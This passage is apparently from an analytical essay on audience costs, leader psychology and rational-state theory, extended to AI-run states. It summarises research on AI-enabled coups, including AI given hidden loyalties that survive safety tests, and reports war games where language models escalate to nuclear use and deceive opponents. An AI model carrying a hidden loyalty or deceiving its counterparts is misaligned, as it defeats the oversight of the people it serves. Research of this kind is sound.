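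Autocrats may have audiences too. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an audience need only meet three conditions: its members must be able to act together against the leader, they must dislike empty threats, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is at risk. A politburo or a military junta can meet all three. Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not personally control. Stalin did control his secret police, so his colleagues could hardly discuss removing him. In Weeks's data, democracies signalled their resolve no better than most kinds of autocracy, but better than regimes built around one man.

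The most recent experiment, reported in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Takei, Moon and Imada asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign country wanted the United States to leave a military base. Some read that the country's leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then done nothing, while others read that he had made no threat. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve of him was about 29 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Before they learned how the crisis ended, participants who read about a threat were also over 20 points more likely to expect an attack. Whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship made no significant difference.

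This answers part of Snyder and Borghard's fourth point, since people in a threatened country can apparently recognise audience costs in a survey where the situation is explained to them. But it doesn't show that a leader like Khrushchev would recognise them in a real crisis. People may also believe a threat because they learn from it what a leader wants, without thinking about what will happen to him if he retreats.

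Peace depends at least as much on promises not to fight as on threats to fight, but the evidence that domestic audiences make such promises believable is weaker. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that a public that values consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. They found such a penalty, though it was smaller than the one for an empty threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found a penalty for empty threats, but found none for broken promises. Domestic audiences may therefore be better at making a leader's threats believable than at making her reassurances believable.

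A country's expectations about the future can also affect how much a penalty matters. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which estimates audience costs from a model of repeated disputes, notes that a country may accept a large penalty for backing down if it expects lasting peace in return. It has much less reason to accept one if it expects another crisis next year.

### States that need fewer people

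Domestic audiences have power partly because governments need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served human interests fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately influence the state by voting and protesting, and the state depends on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives the state a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content even where they cannot vote, since dictators also need people to staff the police.

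If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, they would also generate most of the tax revenue. Suppose half of a country's individual taxpayers refuse to pay for an unpopular war. If the government gets 90 per cent of its revenue from individuals, it loses 45 per cent and will probably have to negotiate. If it gets 10 per cent from them and the rest from AI companies, it loses 5 per cent and can continue the war.

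Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that some of them may have relatives in it. An army of machines need not have this weakness, and AI surveillance might allow the government to stop a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections and parliaments to survive for some time in such a state, while politicians rely on AI systems to draft and explain the laws. Citizens would still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

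Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people, and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is useful, but there are exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Citizens who are given firm rights before AI replaces their labour might likewise keep those rights. They could also own shares in the AI companies, although they would still need a way to stop the government from taking the shares.

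Kulveit and colleagues think competition will make governments automate anyway, because a state that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. This resembles Waltz's argument that careless states suffer under anarchy, and it has the same problem, since stronger states have not been reliably better at surviving. A government may still automate because it fears falling behind, even if the fear is unjustified.

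*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters because a gradual process gives people time to react. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote in at least the next election. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures reinforce one another, so companies enriched by AI could spend some of their profits persuading voters and legislators not to interfere. Whether workers would use their votes before companies did this probably varies from country to country.

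### Taking power without supporters

Nobody in *Gradual Disempowerment* has to plan the outcome. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers people who do plan it. Someone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working and a population that doesn't go on strike. Forethought argues that AI able to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design could remove each of these needs, and describes three ways this might help a small group:

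- The head of a government or an army could replace people with AI systems that obey only him.
- The developers of an AI system could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep through safety tests and act on after a military had deployed it.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to design weapons or break into military networks.

The first could begin without a conspiracy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival. The robots' designers train them to obey the law and the head of state, but don't specify what to do if the two conflict. The gap might go unnoticed until a president gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

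A state that one person ran through loyal machines would fit the unitary model unusually well. It would have no ministries with their own priorities and no officer like Petrov who might decide that an alarm was false. Its goals would be the ruler's, so a foreign government would need to study only the ruler to predict the state's actions.

Hidden loyalties would have the opposite effect. Foreign governments might sign a disarmament treaty with a president who sincerely meant to keep it, while the systems controlling the weapons obeyed the head of the company that built them. The president's promise would then fail as Sato's did, because someone else had a veto, but neither the president nor the foreign governments would know about it.

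### Cheaper wars and weaker promises

The people a government needs can restrain it from going to war, because they pay for the war and die in it. They can also help it make credible threats and promises. A government that no longer needed them would be freer to go to war but less able to make its threats and promises credible.

A government that replaces its soldiers with robots has less reason to avoid war. If two evenly matched states would each lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If robots reduce one government's loss to 0.02, it will demand at least 0.48. Peaceful deals are still possible, so lower losses need not lead to more wars. But the range has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.12, so a smaller mistake about who would win could prevent a deal.

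RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, studied this with a model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chances, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. It describes each effect as marginal and none as guaranteed. It also tested whether robotic weapons would make the Russian public more willing to support an intervention, and found no significant effect, while moral arguments had more influence. The test covered only one scenario, but the result is evidence against the view that people oppose wars mainly because their own soldiers might die, and will stop objecting once machines do the fighting.

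Replacing soldiers with machines might not spare people for long. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) asks whether war will continue to demand human sacrifice. If a government can lose a thousand robots without much regret, its enemy has a reason to attack something the government would regret losing more, such as a city's power supply.

The effect on threats is less obvious, because automation could make both fighting and backing down less damaging for the leader with the disputed island.

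| | Value of war to the leader | Cost of backing down | What the leader does if the rival resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human army, strong audience | −0.2 | 0.3 | Fights |
| Human army, weak audience | −0.2 | 0.05 | Backs down |
| Robot army, strong audience | −0.04 | 0.3 | Fights |
| Robot army, weak audience | −0.04 | 0.05 | Fights |

A ruler with a robot army may not need a domestic audience to make a threat believable, because everyone can see that he would lose little by going to war. This can help keep the peace if the threat is to defend an ally. RAND recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, so that rivals will believe it would resist an attack on a third country.

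Promises of restraint fare worse. Suppose a leader would gain 0.1 by attacking a neighbour she has promised to leave alone, but would lose 0.3 at home by breaking her word, so she keeps the promise. If the penalty falls to 0.05, she attacks. Cheaper weapons would increase her gain from attacking. The failed replication suggests that voters may not impose much of a penalty for breaking this kind of promise. Still, treaties have other supporters at home, including the legislators who ratified them, the courts that enforce them and the companies that have invested because of them. A government that could ignore all of these groups would find it harder to reassure anyone.

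A state without a domestic audience would also bargain differently. With nobody to ratify its agreements, it would have a larger win-set (the range of deals it could accept), including deals that a democracy's senate would reject. It would never fail to deliver because of a lost vote. But its negotiators could no longer say that they would like to accept an offer but could not get it approved at home, so rivals might push them for more concessions. The state could also abandon an agreement as easily as it had made one.

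### What could replace an audience

If citizens lose control over a government, something else might take over part of their role. Weeks's three conditions are a reasonable test of a substitute. It must be able to punish the ruler, it must object to the right things, and foreigners must be able to see it.

Rival agencies could meet the conditions if each had its own AI systems and could block the others. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to carry out a coup. This proposal is meant to protect democracy, but it could also make foreign policy more credible. If three agencies had to approve a treaty, breaking it would probably require all three as well. The agencies would need different systems for this to work. If they all ran copies of one model, a single hidden loyalty or change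 to the training could make all three act together.

The owners of AI companies might also be able to punish a ruler by withdrawing their services. They would have reason to oppose a war that endangered their data centres, though some might profit from one. A ruler with enough loyal robots could seize the companies, so an owner's power over the state depends on keeping some control over systems the state already uses.

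Foreigners can easily see published rules, but publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a ruler who breaks it will be punished. A government could announce that its military AI will refuse to attack first. If the ruler can change the rule overnight, the announcement is only as credible as his word. It is more credible if it works like a commitment through code, so that others can inspect the systems and nobody can change them alone.

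A machine can replace an audience more completely when it carries out a threat automatically. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system meant to allow nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed its leaders. A government that truly hands such a decision to a machine doesn't need voters to stop it from backing down. But it also can't back down if the threat was a mistake or the warning was false.

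An AI actor would have no citizens, so it would depend on such substitutes from the start. If it consisted of many copies that had to agree before acting, the copies could ratify or reject one another's deals, and the AI would have a win-set much as a state does. Copies that always agreed wouldn't constrain the negotiator, because none of them would ever use its veto.

The most natural objection is that some human audience would remain. Fearon counted rival ministers and politburos among the audiences leaders have faced, and a ruler who no longer needed taxpayers would presumably still need generals, engineers and advisers. They could remove the ruler for a humiliating retreat, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. While they still had some power, they would also have a strong reason to resist being replaced.

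Forethought answers that AI could eventually replace even a ruler's closest allies. They could prevent this only if they acted together in time, but each might prefer to stay loyal a little longer, since the first to object would be the easiest to dismiss. Advisers who owe their positions entirely to the ruler are especially unlikely to move against him, which is one reason rulers like Saddam Hussein filled high offices with relatives.

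Even if the elite kept its power, it would not do everything that a wider public does. Suppose the ten people who own a country's data centres can dismiss its ruler. Foreign governments may then believe his threats of war, because they know the ten could dismiss him for backing down. But if none of the ten would have to fight in the war or give up anything to pay for it, they would have little reason to stop him from carrying out the threats.

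## Leaders' psychology and misperception as evidence against the rational state

A leader who has satisfied every audience at home can still end up at war by misreading the other side. The bargaining models allow a state to be uncertain, but they assume that it draws sensible conclusions from what it knows. They also imply that who holds office hardly matters, since any rational leader with the same goals and information would choose the same policy. Psychologists and political scientists have found considerable evidence against both ideas.

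### Seeing what one expects to see

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968) lists fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread one another. The main one is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they feel sure of the theory. One of its examples is from April 1940, when British and Norwegian officials detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the ships' early course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would have taken the same course, and the invasion surprised both countries.

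Suppose the analysts had put the chance of a breakout at 90 per cent and the chance of an invasion at 10 per cent. The ships' course was equally likely either way, so it should not have changed these figures. The mistake was to count it as confirmation and become more confident. Analysts who avoided this mistake would still have expected a breakout, and Jervis thinks only that the officials should have been a bit less confident in their interpretation, not that it was foolish.

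Jervis is also careful about the general tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, because nobody can revise a theory every time a stray report contradicts it. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, put a question mark beside the observation, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. Yet an astronomer who chased every odd reading would never finish anything. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but in Jervis's view both men interpreted each ambiguous Nazi action to fit what they already believed. Still, he thinks leaders and scholars err more often by being too closed to new information than by being too open to it.

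### Rivals who look united and hostile

Governments also tend to see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is. In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Officials in each capital tended to assume that their own agents were following instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy, so both sides became more suspicious. Jervis argues that this happens because officials see the quarrels and muddle behind their own government's decisions but only the end product of a rival's.

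Leaders who treat a rival state as one person make the same assumption as theorists who treat states as unitary actors, but leaders have the power to act on it. In Samoa, this assumption helped to make the dispute worse. A scholar explaining such a dispute therefore has to distinguish how united each state was from how united its rival believed it to be.

Jervis thinks governments also overestimate hostility. After defeating France in 1871, Bismarck mainly wanted to keep things as they were, but for at least ten years most European statesmen thought he was planning further aggression. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier manoeuvres to prepare for war.

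Some of this suspicion may be prudent. If a state would lose 10 units from an unnecessary arms race and 100 from misplaced trust, it should arm whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that its neighbour is hostile. An observer who sees it arm can't tell whether it has misjudged the neighbour or is guarding against a threat it considers unlikely. But this calculation leaves out the risk that arming can make a friendly neighbour hostile.

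People also overrate their own influence on others, but mainly when they like the result. American representatives in revolutionary Russia protested several Bolshevik actions, and when the Bolsheviks changed course, the representatives believed their protests were largely the reason. Leaders usually attribute a rival's unwelcome actions to the rival's own motives. Chamberlain, for example, did not see that Hitler was acting partly because he believed the British were weak. More often, Jervis thinks, leaders fail to see that the other side is afraid of them.

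These cases illustrate how misperception works, but they are weaker evidence of how often it causes war. Historians tend to look for misperception in cases that ended badly, and they already know the outcome. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) emphasizes how hard it is to identify misperceptions and assess their effects. A scholar has to establish what the rival really intended, and then show that a leader who had known it would have acted differently.

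### Biases that favour hawks

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter knows the right answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon went through the errors that psychologists had found in recent decades and noticed that nearly all of them would make a hawkish adviser more persuasive than he deserved to be. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, discuss seven:

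| Bias | Example of the evidence | Likely effect in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | In one survey, 94 per cent of professors thought they taught better than their institution's average | Both sides expect to win |
| Fundamental attribution error | Readers thought essayists believed what they wrote about Castro, even when someone had assigned them the position | Leaders blame a rival's character and overlook its circumstances |
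| Illusion of transparency | Liars overestimated how obvious their lies were | Leaders see no need to reassure a rival |
| Loss aversion | Owners of a mug wanted $7.12 for it; others valued the same mug at $3.50 | Fair exchanges of concessions look unfair to both sides |
| Risk seeking in losses | Most people prefer a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $900 | The losing side fights on |
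| Pseudo-certainty | People facing a two-stage gamble ignore the chance that the second stage never comes | Leaders plan for war as though it were certain |
| Reactive devaluation | Israeli Jews liked an Israeli peace plan less when they thought Palestinians had written it | Leaders reject good offers |

Fearon doubted that many leaders liked risk enough to rule out a deal. The experiments suggest that ordinary people come to like risk that much when every option looks like a loss. Suppose B has just taken a province from A. Kahneman and Renshon think people adapt to gains faster than to losses, so B may already regard the province as its own while A still does too. Each side then sees an even split as the loss of half the province. Suppose this feels 0.7 times as bad as losing all of it. Suppose also that war would give each side an even chance of keeping the whole province, and that fighting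 adds 0.1 to each side's loss on the same scale. The expected loss from war is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so both would rather fight than split the province evenly. Any other division would leave one side with less than half, and that side would fight. If both were indifferent to risk, they would both prefer any deal that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the province to war.

Kahneman and Renshon find pseudo-certainty in the Israeli debate of the 1970s about returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. Hawks argued, correctly, that the Sinai would be invaluable in a war, but this mattered only if there was a war. Suppose that with the Sinai, Israel faced a 40 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance of losing any war that occurred, while without it the figures were 10 and 20 per cent. Giving up the territory would double the chance of losing a war if one occurred, but reduce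 the overall risk of defeat from 4 per cent to 2. Israel returned the Sinai, and the two countries have been at peace for decades.

Their example of the illusion of transparency comes from the Korean War. In 1950, American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought it obvious that the forces had no hostile intentions towards China. Chinese leaders, who had already warned that they would intervene, sent almost 800,000 troops.

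The seven biases don't always help hawks. Kahneman and Renshon concede that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations as well as about war, and that a belief in Hitler's bad character would have served Europe well in the 1930s. Loss aversion should also make a contented state reluctant to gamble what it has. The biases favor hawks most clearly where a conflict already exists.

Most of the experiments behind Kahneman and Renshon's list of biases had nothing to do with conflict. One exception is a 2006 war game run by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, in which players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to have overrated themselves beforehand, although the effect was statistically significant only for men. Kahneman and Renshon say they have found no deep reason why the biases favor hawkish choices, and that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision.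 They offer their list as a guide to what historians might look for.

### Whether it matters who leads

Biases could be universal, in which case leaders would be much alike. It is hard to test whether leaders differ, because countries often change leaders in turbulent times, and the turbulence itself may change policy. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss*, avoided this problem by studying assassination attempts, whose success can depend on luck. In November 1939, for example, bad weather kept Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. Had he stayed 13 minutes longer, a bomb would probably have killed him.

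Jones and Olken collected data on 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They focused on the 251 in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, 59 of which killed the leader. Before the attacks, the countries where leaders died were similar to those where leaders survived on seven of the eight measures they checked, all except population. Later differences between the two groups are therefore probably due to whether the leader survived.

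Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed, and the effects on institutions were still visible ten years later. The death of a democratic leader had no such effect. The results for war were weaker. Assassinations intensified small conflicts already under way, and there was some evidence that they shortened large ones.

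This is good evidence that autocrats are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence about why states go to war. A murder may also disrupt a government in ways that a retirement would not. The comparison can't separate the effect of killing a leader from the effect of a failed attempt, since a survivor may crack down on his opponents. Jones and Olken attribute most of the difference to the deaths, but consider that part of their analysis more speculative.

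Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied which leaders are more likely to fight. *Introducing the LEAD Data Set* (Ellis, Horowitz and Stam 2015) describes records of the childhood, education, family, military service and work of over 2,000 leaders who governed between 1875 and 2004. Their book *Why Leaders Fight* uses these records to give each leader a risk score. *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz 2016) singles out two backgrounds that make leaders more willing to use force. Former rebels have already won a gamble that usually fails. Leaders who served in the military but never saw combat know how to use force but have not faced death in battle.

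Kaiser Wilhelm II fits the second description. Jimmy Carter, who served on submarines, also fits it, but he was hardly an aggressive president. The three describe their findings as averages. They also report that a leader's riskiness matters much more in an autocracy, where fewer people can stop him, which agrees with the results on assassination.

Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, found the book's evidence persuasive but questioned some of its data, in which Croatia's Franjo Tudjman is responsible for starting the Bosnian war and Serbia's Slobodan Milosevic largely is not. He also mentioned José Figueres Ferrer, a Costa Rican president with a risky background who abolished his army, which the book treats as a different sort of risk. If starting a war and abolishing an army can both count as taking risks, the score is a poor guide to which one a leader will do.

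A more basic problem is that rebels tend to win power in unstable countries, which may fight more wars whoever leads them. Jones and Olken's study compared leaders separated by luck, but no similar luck determines whether a country is led by a former rebel or a former lawyer.

Leaders' personal memories also affect their judgment. Anthony Eden left the British government in 1938 because of his views on foreign policy, and events proved him right. Jervis suggests that this made Eden quicker to see another Hitler in Egypt's President Nasser when the two came into conflict during Eden's time as prime minister. Another prime minister with the same intelligence reports might have judged Nasser differently.

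### Do groups correct their members?

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were about as biased as individuals. The experiments covered reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses, and the intentionality bias, which is the tendency to assume that others meant the harm they did. Whether a group had a leader or decided as equals made no significant difference, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. This evidence weakens the argument that leaders seldom decide alone, so advisers might catch their mistakes and make the state more rational than anyone in it.

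When advisers pool their estimates in discussion, their individual errors tend to cancel out, but a bias they all share remains. Suppose five advisers share a bias that raises their estimates of the chance of victory by 15 percentage points, and each also makes a separate error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Averaging their estimates would reduce the effect of the separate errors, but the 15-point overestimate would remain.

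In *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea that groups are a "panacea" for bad decisions. Unlike cabinets, the experimental groups had no intelligence services or years of working together. But *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), which examines how the balance of experience between presidents and their advisers affects decisions about war, argues that seasoned advisers can't make up for a president who doesn't know enough to supervise them.

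Jervis recommends appointing devil's advocates, preferably people who believe the unpopular view and have a stake in it. He thinks the attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if someone's job in 1941 had been to prove that Japan would attack there. But devil's advocates take up time and cause dissension, and a government that listened to all of them would be alarmed about everything.

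### Good predictions from false assumptions

Another defence accepts the psychological evidence but denies that it matters. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but we can predict his shots quite well by supposing that he does. In the same way, a theorist might predict what states do by supposing that they weigh every option correctly.

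The billiard player is an expert because people who miss too often don't become experts. States face no equally reliable test, since careless ones have often survived. Random errors might still cancel out over many decisions, but hawkish biases push both sides of a dispute in the same direction. War is also rare. If 95 of 100 crises ended peacefully, a model that always predicted a settlement would be right 95 times but wrong about every war.

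The rational model has a more modest use that survives this objection, because it does not require anyone to believe that states are rational. Scholars can use it to work out what two states would have gained by settling, and so what an explanation of their war has to account for. Secrets, an inability to commit and misjudgement are then rival explanations, and the historian has to find out which applies.

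### Rationality as a credible theory

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato defend the stronger claim that states really are rational most of the time. In *How States Think* (2023), they call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from proper deliberation among the people in charge. A theory can be credible without being true, as long as its assumptions are realistic, its logic is consistent and substantial evidence supports it. They reject expected utility as the standard because policymakers usually lack the information it requires, as Doğan explains in a review also titled *How States Think*.

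Mearsheimer and Rosato judge a decision's rationality by the process that led to it, regardless of its outcome. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *How States Think*, they regard Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as more rational than America's 2003 invasion of Iraq. They judge most of their cases rational, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

Mearsheimer and Rosato are right that a bad result doesn't prove bad reasoning, as the German ships off Norway illustrate. But several reviewers thought their definition of rationality was too easy to satisfy. The Mises Institute's reviewer called it "a low bar indeed", noting that it admits theories they think are bad, such as the one behind the expansion of NATO. The Independent Institute's reviewer objected that a theory's credibility is a personal judgement, and Lawfare's reviewer found that the case studies had too little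 evidence to be convincing.

In *Essence of Decision Making*, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) pointed out that another critic, Keren Yarhi-Milo, never defined rationality herself, and they objected to her treating mental shortcuts and emotions as signs of irrationality in a leader. Asking for a definition is fair, since nobody can count irrational states without a standard, but it doesn't make their own standard any stricter. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024), by Joshua Kertzer, who also led the group experiments, adds that Mearsheimer and Rosato's book misreads its opponents. Psychologists who revise one assumption of a model, such as that gains and losses count equally, are not saying that people are irrational.

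Mearsheimer and Rosato's definition of rationality makes it hard to predict what a rational state will do. On one credible theory, democracies rarely fight one another, so bringing eastern Europe into NATO would make war less likely. On another, great powers fear alliances near their borders, so expansion would make war more likely. By Mearsheimer and Rosato's test, expanding NATO and refusing to expand it could both have been rational. A foreign government that knew only that the United States was rational could not have predicted which it would choose. The bargaining models require a rational state to have a best option, but a state that is rational by this definition may have several options that contradict each other.

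Two states that each act on a credible theory could go to war even if neither had secrets, because each state's theory might predict that it would win. Fearon's account of rational actors would have to explain why the two states disagreed.

### Mistaken agents

The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumptions that states perceive each other accurately and that, at least in autocracies, leaders are interchangeable. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that a state can act as one body. People have all seven biases and are still agents. A government that plans its defences around a wrong estimate is acting on a belief, and only something with beliefs can be mistaken. A dominant leader's delusions may even make the state more unified, because everyone acts on the same mistake.

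Some misperceptions do reveal a divided state. On 27 November 1941, officials in Washington warned General Short in Hawaii to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage. The officials also wrongly believed that he was receiving the decoded Japanese messages that would have made the warning clear. But this was a failure to share information inside an organisation, which is closer to Allison's work on how organisations behave than to individual bias.

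### Leaders without human psychology

An AI-run state would have no leader with Eden's memories, and exhaustion or wounded pride need not affect its decisions. Removing these causes of error would have some value. But the German ships would have taken the same course whoever was watching them. A flawless reasoner who began with the analysts' figures would still have put the chance of a breakout at 90 per cent, and would have been as surprised as the analysts were.

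Rivals would still try to deceive an AI system, and in one respect this might be easier than deceiving a human leader. A rival that stole a copy of the system could test many false stories on it and use one that worked.

The system's theories would also depend on what it learned from, as leaders' theories do. When Truman heard that North Korea had invaded the South, he first thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. Jervis thinks leaders most readily draw on events that were frequent, important or close to them. A language model trained on human writing is trained on many accounts of Munich but hardly any of most crises that subsided. Researchers would have to measure whether this gives language models the same biases as people, but there is no reason to expect their training to make them neutral.

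Differences between leaders might persist even if AI models ran governments. Replacing the model would be a change of leader, and it could happen in every ministry at once. Foreign governments that had spent months learning how the old model responded to threats would have to start again. Any number of copies could easily serve as devil's advocates, but they might all share a blind spot.

People would misperceive AI too. Jervis thinks a false image takes the most rethinking to correct when the observer has no concept for what he is facing, as when China first dealt with the industrial West in the nineteenth century. Officials who met an AI actor for the first time would probably think of it as a foreign power, the nearest concept they had. If one copy of a model broke into a power station, they might assume that it was carrying out a policy, as Washington and Berlin did over Samoa, even though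 the other copies might have no information about the break-in.

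## How AI systems behave when they decide for states

Researchers can study machine leaders by putting a language model in charge of a state in a simulated crisis and recording what it does. They can then test the model for several properties of a rational actor. A rational actor's choices should respond to changes in incentives but not to changes in the wording of a problem. They should also fit its estimate of what its opponent will do, even if that estimate is wrong.

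### Early war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, governed eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations. Every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and none showed significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. The nations also built up their armies.

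The eight copies had the same weights but became rivals because their instructions differed. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Later training also made a large difference. GPT-4-Base, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, and its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The other models used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions or less.

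*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked for a discussion among the players or only for the team's decision. A model can therefore choose a different foreign policy when it simulates a cabinet's discussion than when it decides for the state directly. The simulated discussions were not very convincing, because the players hardly responded to one another and their backgrounds didn't affect the results as real players' backgrounds did.

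All the models in these two studies are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues ran each combination of model and scenario only ten times.

### What moves a model towards war

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, wrote five scenarios modelled on conflicts of this century and varied seven facts in each to make 128 versions of every scenario. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each version 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all, rating from 0 to 100 how definitely it would order an invasion. Its average rating was 35.

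| Change in the scenario | Average effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of victory of at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −8.9 |
| More deaths among the state's own soldiers | −7.6 |
| Larger economic loss | −6.5 |
| More civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Opportunity closing soon | +1.1 |

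Most of these effects are in the direction a rational-actor model predicts. The last one is surprising, because a state that expects to grow weaker should be much more willing to attack now. But the scenarios specified only whether the window of opportunity was closing or would stay open for a year, not what the state would lose by waiting, so this is a weak test of the theory of commitment problems.

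Chupilkin also gave one scenario to four other models and considered the results remarkably consistent. The models mostly agreed on which facts favoured war, but their average ratings ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that would matter to a neighbouring state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost 8 points less willing to invade when victory was likely, which is hard to explain as a rational choice.

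The wording also makes it unclear what the highest average rating measures. Every scenario ended with the question of whether to invade Country B, but in the one with that rating, Country B was a partner that had asked for help against an invader.

### Nuclear crises between models

Chupilkin's scenarios had no opponent that was also making choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, each model predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 on Payne's scale.

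At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the simulation escalated its less extreme choices. No model made even a minimal concession.

The models responded to incentives. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline, where it escalated much further. A leader who will otherwise lose on the last turn has little reason not to gamble. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, and four games are too few to establish that a model is passive.

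Payne thinks the models deceived each other, and the better evidence for this is in their private notes. Claude, for example, wrote that an accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one, since its opponent didn't know it was an accident. The gap between the models' announcements and their actions is weaker evidence. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, while its actions in the range that included the first use of nuclear weapons went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. But in Payne's fullest description of a turn, each side saw the other's announcement only afterwards, along with the action, so a false announcement could damage or build a reputation but could not hide an attack. Payne's main example of a surprise attack by GPT-5.2 is weaker still, because the model had announced an attack at level 725 and chose exactly that,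 before an accident raised it to 1,000.

They also misread each other, much as human leaders do. Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on the scale, and Gemini's by 149. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and took an earlier empty threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

In the game, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne presents GPT-5.2's early defeats as a challenge to the political realists' view that power determines outcomes, since the model had more nuclear weapons than its opponents and still lost. But these rules put restraint at a disadvantage, whatever is true of real states.

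### A game that never mentions states

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. Two agents each choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. For each agent, the best outcome is attacking alone, followed by peace, then both attacking, and last being attacked while doing nothing, which makes the game a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of the basic version and of three variations, always against copies of themselves. The last column below follows from Chupilkin's counts of attackers.

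| Version | Games ending in war (of 80) | Wars that began in round one | Share of agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52 | 51 | 49% |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 62% |
| Agents know there are ten rounds | 80 | 60 | 83% |
| Agents can send public messages | 34 | 33 | 26% |

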